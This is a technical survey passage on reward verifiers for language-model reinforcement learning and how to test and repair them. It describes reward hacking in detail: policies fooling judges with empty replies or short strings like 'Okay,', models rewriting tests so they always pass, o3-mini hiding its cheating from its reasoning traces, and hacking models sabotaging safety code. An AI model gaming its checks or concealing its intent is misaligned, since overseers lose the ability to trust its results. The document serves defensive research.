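Some methods reward the policy without judging its answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, in which the policy writes a reasoning trace and stops before the final answer. The training software then adds the reference answer, calculates how likely the policy was to write it, and uses that probability as the reward.

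Suppose the policy would write the reference answer 70% of the time after a given trace. An exact-match checker would give that trace a reward of 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree always gives it 0.7, the probability of the reference answer, which is the same on average but less noisy. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same expected updates when only one string counts as correct, and that VeriFree's updates vary no more than the checker's.

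Each update makes traces with above-average rewards more likely and trains the policy to write the reference answer after each trace, in proportion to that trace's reward. If a trace wrongly concludes that 7 apples are left when the reference answer is 6, the policy is unlikely to write 6, so the reward is low and the update does little to teach the policy to follow bad reasoning with the right answer. Two earlier methods gave every trace full weight when training on the reference answer, which Zhou and colleagues suggest may be why those methods did worse than training with a verifier.

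The main weakness is handling questions with several correct answers. If the reference is "3 hours" and the policy nearly always writes "180 minutes", sound reasoning gets almost no reward. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by using only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, adding equivalent reference answers improved results slightly.

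They compared VeriFree with General-Verifier on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, using Qwen3 base models of three sizes.

| Policy | MMLU-Pro, General-Verifier | MMLU-Pro, VeriFree | SuperGPQA, General-Verifier | SuperGPQA, VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 47.0 | 46.9 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B | 63.0 | 63.5 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B | 65.9 | 67.2 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matched or slightly beat the judge in each case. A designer may therefore not need a judge for questions with short, nearly unique answers. These results don't extend to long answers, where the probability of reproducing one exact wording is tiny.

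RLPR, another method from 2025, reduces this problem by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. For a 20-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.12 and the average is 0.9. RLPR also subtracts the score the answer would get without any reasoning, so a trace gets little reward if the answer was already likely without it. The reward still depends on the wording of one reference answer.

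### Why a more accurate verifier often adds little

In Ma and colleagues' comparison, a verifier that accepted more than three times as many correct answers raised accuracy by at most two points. One reason is that a policy can often adapt to a checker's false negatives by changing how it formats its answers, as in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. This is easy for fractions and units but much harder for piecewise functions, which may have no format that the rules can parse reliably. Better verdicts made a large difference for these functions.

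Another reason is that the rules may already classify most answers correctly. On DeepScaleR, the best hybrid verifier raised recall from 93.5% to 98.7%, so it changed the verdict on only about one in 20 correct answers.

Random errors also mostly just slow learning, so a less accurate verifier does not necessarily produce a worse policy. Aggarwal and colleagues' trained judge was 92% accurate with the reference answer and about 82% accurate without it, yet the policies trained with each version scored 43.2 and 43.4. The judge without the reference may have compensated by relying more on the reasoning, but the researchers did not test this.

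An accuracy test measures a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of answers, while the policy keeps changing its answers in response to the reward. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the model it came from, but the policy could find its few weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. For a designer choosing between two reasonably accurate judges, resistance to this kind of exploitation probably matters more than another point or two of accuracy.

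### Weighing the cost

The untrained judge added 25.7% to Huang and colleagues' training time. Their runs lasted about three days on 32 GPUs, so this comes to roughly 18 extra hours for a gain of 2.3 points.

A hybrid saves limited computation because the judge must read every answer that the rules reject. In the xVerify run, the hybrid accepted between 43% and 56% of rollouts, so even near the end of the run the judge had to read at least 3,600 of the 8,192 rollouts in each batch. It would have to read more on harder problems.

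Larger judges need a lot of compute relative to the models they train. Aggarwal and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge was about 19 times the size of its policy, and training it took 128 GPUs, twice as many as training the policy. gpt-oss-120b takes less compute to run than its size suggests because it uses only about five billion of its parameters for each token. Comparing responses in pairs also adds compute, since eight rollouts require 56 judgements if every pair is compared in both orders, but only eight if each rollout is scored separately.

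VeriFree requires no second model. The policy processes the trace and reference answer once, without generating text, which takes little time compared with generating the rollout. Where its assumptions hold, VeriFree takes less compute than any other alternative to a judge.

### Which verifier to use for each kind of task

The table combines these training runs with the evidence from earlier sections. Evidence is "strong" when several training comparisons agree, "moderate" when there are only one or two comparisons or their results are mixed, and "weak" when it comes mostly from accuracy tests or from training runs without a direct comparison.

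| Task | Verifier the evidence favours | Likely error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short numerical answers | An answer comparer that tidies the text first, with a small judge for rejected answers if the budget allows | Rejects right answers in an unfamiliar form | Strong: judges usually add only one or two points |
| Complex expressions | A large general-purpose judge with the reference answer, ideally trained on the policy's own answers | Accepts answers that are nearly right, or replies the policy has learned will pass | Moderate: the gains are large, but most come from one group of researchers |
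| Code | Extensive tests, run where the policy can't alter them | Accepts faulty programs that no test exposes | Moderate: leaky tests did little harm in one careful study of small models and short programs |
| Puzzles | A program that checks the rules, or a solver if the task asks for the best solution | Accepts answers that meet the rules but miss the purpose of the task | Moderate: code clearly beat a model's worked answers on one of two benchmarks |
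| Science questions | A hybrid with a judge that resists empty and misleading replies, or VeriFree if answers are very short | Rules reject varied wording, and policies can exploit the judge | Moderate: gains range from 0.4 to 3.6 points, and one judge left the policy below its starting score |
| Proofs | Lean if the theorem is already formal, and otherwise a trained proof grader | Lean accepts proofs of a mistranslated theorem, and graders miss invalid steps | Weak: no study has compared the two as rewards for whole proofs |
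| Open-ended work | A strong judge with a detailed rubric, plus regular checks by people or unrelated judges | Rewards responses that satisfy the rubric or deceive the judge without being better | Weak: policies have deceived even strong judges |

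## Testing a verifier before and during training

A designer has to test a verifier on answers from the policy it will grade, both before training and as the policy changes.

### Estimating the error rates

The first step is to collect rollouts from the policy and have people label each final answer right or wrong without seeing the verifier's verdict. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives the false-positive and false-negative rates. The sample needs plenty of both right and wrong answers. If the policy solves 10% of the problems, it takes about 2,000 rollouts to get 200 right answers.

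Suppose the verifier accepts 180 of 200 right answers and none of 200 wrong ones. Recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. The sample can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%, because a verifier with that rate would still have a 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of rejecting all 200 wrong answers. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of wrong answers tested, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 of them.

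Even a false positive rate of 1.5% can matter. In a batch of 8,192 rollouts, the size Huang and colleagues used, it would produce about 61 false positives if half the answers were wrong. If those false positives shared a feature, the policy could learn to produce it.

The calculation also assumes the answers are independent. With the correlation of 0.53 that Xin measured within groups of eight, 200 answers from 25 problems would count as only about 200/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 42, independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 7%. Taking one answer from each of 200 problems is better.

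Test suites for code need a separate estimate of the false-positive rate for each problem. Zhang's audit of 16 programs per problem was good at finding weak suites, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. The audit was less reliable on problems that the untrained policy rarely solved. If only four programs pass and none is a false positive, Zhang calculates that the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 60%. During training, incorrect programs passed the tests for 74 problems that the audit had marked as clean.

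Egashira and colleagues warn that the overall error rate and J predict training outcomes poorly, so a designer should also sort the verifier's mistakes by subject, answer type and format, and look for anything the policy could learn to imitate.

### Probing with answers that should fail

The second step is to write replies that should fail and see whether the verifier accepts them. For a language-model judge, these include blank replies, punctuation, gibberish, stock opening phrases and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted replies containing only punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time.

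*Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends testing a programmatic checker on responses altered so that the correct verdict is known. An altered response might give two contradictory answers, leave out the final-answer marker or mention the right number only in passing. In one test, math-verify accepted all 40 responses that should pass and 10 of 60 that should fail. All ten mentioned the right number in prose without marking it as the final answer. Accepting them is an error only under the paper's strict rule for presenting answers, and some designers might choose to allow it.

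Designers should count parsing failures separately from rejections. In the same study, a program for checking the structure of software commands accepted none of 80 faulty ones, but it had failed to parse any of them. Its apparently perfect score therefore gave no evidence that it could recognise a faulty command.

A fixed list covers only tricks that someone has already thought of. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for new ones by having models predict likely response text, then testing which short strings made a judge accept. They tried six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string worked on more than 90% of the questions. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge accepted the string "Okay," on 85% of MATH questions.

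These figures overstate the risk in training, because the strings replaced the whole response and the search could try hundreds of them on each question. When Li and colleagues added strings to the end of a wrong solution instead, the average acceptance rate was 58% for Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, and at most 28% for the general-purpose judges.

### Predicting which trick a policy will exploit

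A pattern that fools the judge is dangerous only if the policy produces it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore measures a pattern's exposure, which is the share of the policy's responses that use the pattern multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate for it.

Suppose a policy falsely claims that its answer is correct in 2% of its responses, and the judge accepts 61% of these. The policy writes an empty explanation in another 0.5%, and the judge accepts 90% of those. With 256 rollouts per training step, the false claims earn about 3.1 rewards per step and the empty explanations about 1.2. The policy will probably exploit the false claims first, even though the judge accepts them less often.

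Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer, seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. All 12 runs used hard problems. The judge accepted fewer of the other rollouts in a group on hard problems, so early in training an accepted rollout had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems.

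The experiment also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' policy hacked R1-Distill-Verifier but not the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted a lone curly bracket as a correct answer on 63% of problems, and the original model did so on 13%. On hard problems, Lyu and colleagues' policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

Exposure can't predict a trick that the designer hasn't tested. Lyu and colleagues also had to fine-tune their policy to produce the patterns, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of them. Their results show which known trick a policy is likely to exploit first, but not whether it will find a new one.

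A judge can do well on such probes and still fail as a reward. General-Verifier accepted Li and colleagues' strings on at most 3.8% of questions in any set, but when they used it as the reward, training collapsed in all five runs. The policy had learned to submit unfinished solutions, and the judge would make up the missing final answer and accept it.

### Tracking an oracle reward

The third step is to calculate an oracle reward on a sample of rollouts throughout training and compare it with the training reward. The oracle may be an exact program, a group of people, or a strong judge that would cost too much to run on every rollout.

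Every ten training steps, Lyu and colleagues had the policy answer each of 100 held-out problems twice, and compared the answers with the references using a programmatic checker that had no influence on training. They recorded an exploit when the share of answers that were wrong in one particular way and fooled the judge was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. Measuring the increase kept the judge's initial mistakes from counting as hacking. The checker had agreed with hand labels on 195 of 200 responses, and the five it wrongly rejected were correct answers that the policy had not put in a box.

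The table shows how to interpret the two rewards, with examples from earlier sections.

| Training reward and oracle reward | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise and stay close | Verifier errors have little effect on training | Math-verify combined with xVerify |
| A gap exists from the start but doesn't grow | The verifier overstates success, but the policy isn't exploiting it more often | The leaky Python tests |
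| The training reward rises and the oracle reward levels off | More of the reward comes from false positives | Listing the eastbound trains |
| The training reward rises and the oracle reward falls | The policy is replacing real solutions with an exploit | Math-verify combined with R1-Distill-Verifier |

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that makes such a gap easy to measure. The policy must combine given numbers to reach a target and write the result in a program file. It can also edit the target and the test that checks its answer. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while the oracle reward depends on whether the policy solved the original puzzle.

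A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model first trained on another model's traces ended up cheating on 96% of problems by replacing the test with one that always passed. Its training reward was therefore at least 0.96 and its oracle reward at most 0.04. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without those traces cheated on about 60% of problems, usually by changing the target to a number it could reach.

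If no exact oracle is available, a designer can include tasks that have no legitimate solution, so that any pass is evidence of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues report that frontier models cheated on up to 76% of such tasks in the ImpossibleBench benchmark.

Response length is easier to track but gives a less reliable warning of hacking. In Li and colleagues' runs with an unprotected judge, 88% of the false positives were empty responses, so average length fell as hacking spread. But responses also became very short in two of ten runs with a repaired judge, where false positives remained uncommon.

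When the oracle is a language model, it may share the training judge's weaknesses, as gpt-oss-120b did with the deceptive essays. People should therefore read some of the highest-scoring responses. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, an auditing agent with no information about the judge flagged all six hacked runs.

### Measuring again as the policy changes

The fourth step is to repeat the error estimates and probes during training, because a verifier that works well on a weak policy's answers may miss a stronger policy's mistakes.

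In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and grade one another's solutions without reference answers. On math problems, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of wrong solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17% of those from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. J can't exceed the share of wrong solutions that a verifier rejects, so the Qwen2.5 model's J was at most 0.68 on the weaker Llama model's solutions and 0.17 on the stronger Qwen3 model's.

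Zhou and colleagues found more obvious errors, such as contradictions, in the weaker models' solutions. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which made the result look sound.

This is indirect evidence about training, because the researchers compared different models rather than one policy at different stages. A judge that has the reference answer might also be less affected. Gupta and Joshi found no study that directly measured this kind of drift in reinforcement learning with a reference-based verifier.

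Zhang found a similar pattern when two strong models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged programs that had passed leaky tests. Zhang measured the chance that a judge would rate a correct program above a faulty one, where guessing would give 50%. The two judges scored 89% and 79% on programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but only 62% and 64% on their own programs. Each did about as badly on the other's programs, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from judging its own work. The sets of programs also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the drop.

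The exploit can change during a run. Lyu and colleagues trained four policies that often used one trick and less often used a second, which the judge accepted more often. All four exploited the common trick first, but in three the second trick had replaced it by step 300. Once most rollouts used the first trick, only a trick with a higher acceptance rate could earn an above-average reward. Probes run before training would have identified the first exploit but not the one that replaced it.

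### Retraining a judge

Li and colleagues retrained their 30-billion-parameter judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the other half included the strings they had found, realistic wrong answers, and strings placed inside plausible solutions. They then trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen policy on MATH ten times with the original judge and ten times with the retrained one.

The mean number of false positives per run, out of 8,000 responses, fell from 655 with the original judge to 42 with the retrained one. A few very bad runs inflated the original judge's mean, and Gupta and Joshi report that the median fell less, from 168 to 40. Five of the ten runs with the original judge had at least 200 false positives, which they counted as a collapse, but none of the runs with the retrained judge did. On GSM8K, the number of collapsed runs fell from three to none.

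The researchers did not test the retrained judge with a larger policy or outside mathematics. Retraining can also make a judge worse if the examples are too similar. Retraining Omni-Judge on ten strings covering nine kinds of trick reduced its false-positive rate on unfamiliar strings from 30% to 4%, but retraining it on fifty strings, mostly of two kinds, raised the rate to almost 100%. A designer therefore needs to repeat the probes after retraining.

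Blocking one trick with a rule achieves much less. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that the policy had exploited. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

### Repairing tests and training data

Zhang estimated that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives. The estimate comes from counting where those false positives occurred, not from training a policy on the repaired suites. Even replacing every test made little difference to the policy's ability on these short programs.

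Larger coding tasks may benefit more. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), the source of the SWE-bench Verified audit described earlier, Gupta and Joshi confirm faults by running the exploits and supply repairs in the form of tests, which they also run. They report that this process repaired nine of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60. This result doesn't show how the repairs would affect training, but the paper cites Arctic-SWE, a separate project that strengthened tests in three training sets and reported gains.

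Some hacking comes from the traces a policy imitates before reinforcement learning. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini cheated in about 1.2% of the traces that passed the test. Removing these traces before fine-tuning kept the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried.

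They tested the filter on only that model, and the filter needs an exact check of every trace. It also can't prevent cheating that a policy discovers for itself, as the smaller Qwen model did. When an exact check is unavailable, a program can detect edits to the test or target and reduce the reward. This kept cheating below 20% and let the policy keep improving. A strict instruction not to edit the tests also suppressed cheating, but the policy stopped solving the puzzles altogether.

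*Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a reward learned from demonstrations. On the same task, this method nearly matched the accuracy of training on the oracle reward, with little hacking, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The paper warns that the method won't always prevent hacking and that it depends on demonstrations of the desired behaviour.

All these data repairs dealt with cheating that is easy to detect by checking the files. Khalifa and colleagues did not test exploits spread over many steps or a policy that hides what it is doing.

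### What AI developers have disclosed

Developers have reported similar behaviour in much larger systems. Khalifa and colleagues describe a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues in which o3-mini could edit both its code and the tests. It learned to rewrite grading scripts and override the functions that checked its work. Under greater training pressure, it continued to cheat but its intentions no longer showed in its reasoning traces, so reading the traces is not a dependable way to check a grader.

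In another 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated settings, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for safety research. A faulty grader can therefore do more harm than lowering accuracy on the training task.

Outsiders can rarely investigate such failures. Khalifa and colleagues point out that in these developers' systems, the true reward takes a lot of resources to calculate, depends on judgement and relies on private infrastructure. Readers also can't work out a grader's error rate from descriptions of exploits.

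### What a training report should state

Gupta and Joshi propose items for researchers to report. The table combines their main recommendations with details from the testing methods above.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its version, settings and prompt, how it extracts answers, and which grader produced the final test scores |
| Error rates | False positives and false negatives on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, with counts and intervals |
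| Unreadable responses | How many responses the verifier could not parse or judge, separately from those it rejected |
| Probes | Which misleading replies the researchers tried, how often the verifier accepted each, and how often the policy produced it |
| Oracle reward | What the oracle was, how many rollouts it scored and how its reward compared with the training reward over time |
| Results | Scores from the final and best checkpoints, for one attempt and several, with the variation between runs |
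| Comparisons | Results for more than one model family, for random and format-only rewards, and on benchmarks newer than the models |
| Data | How the researchers checked the reference answers, and whether they removed cheating from traces used for fine-tuning |
| Released material | The verifier's individual verdicts and the code needed to reproduce them |
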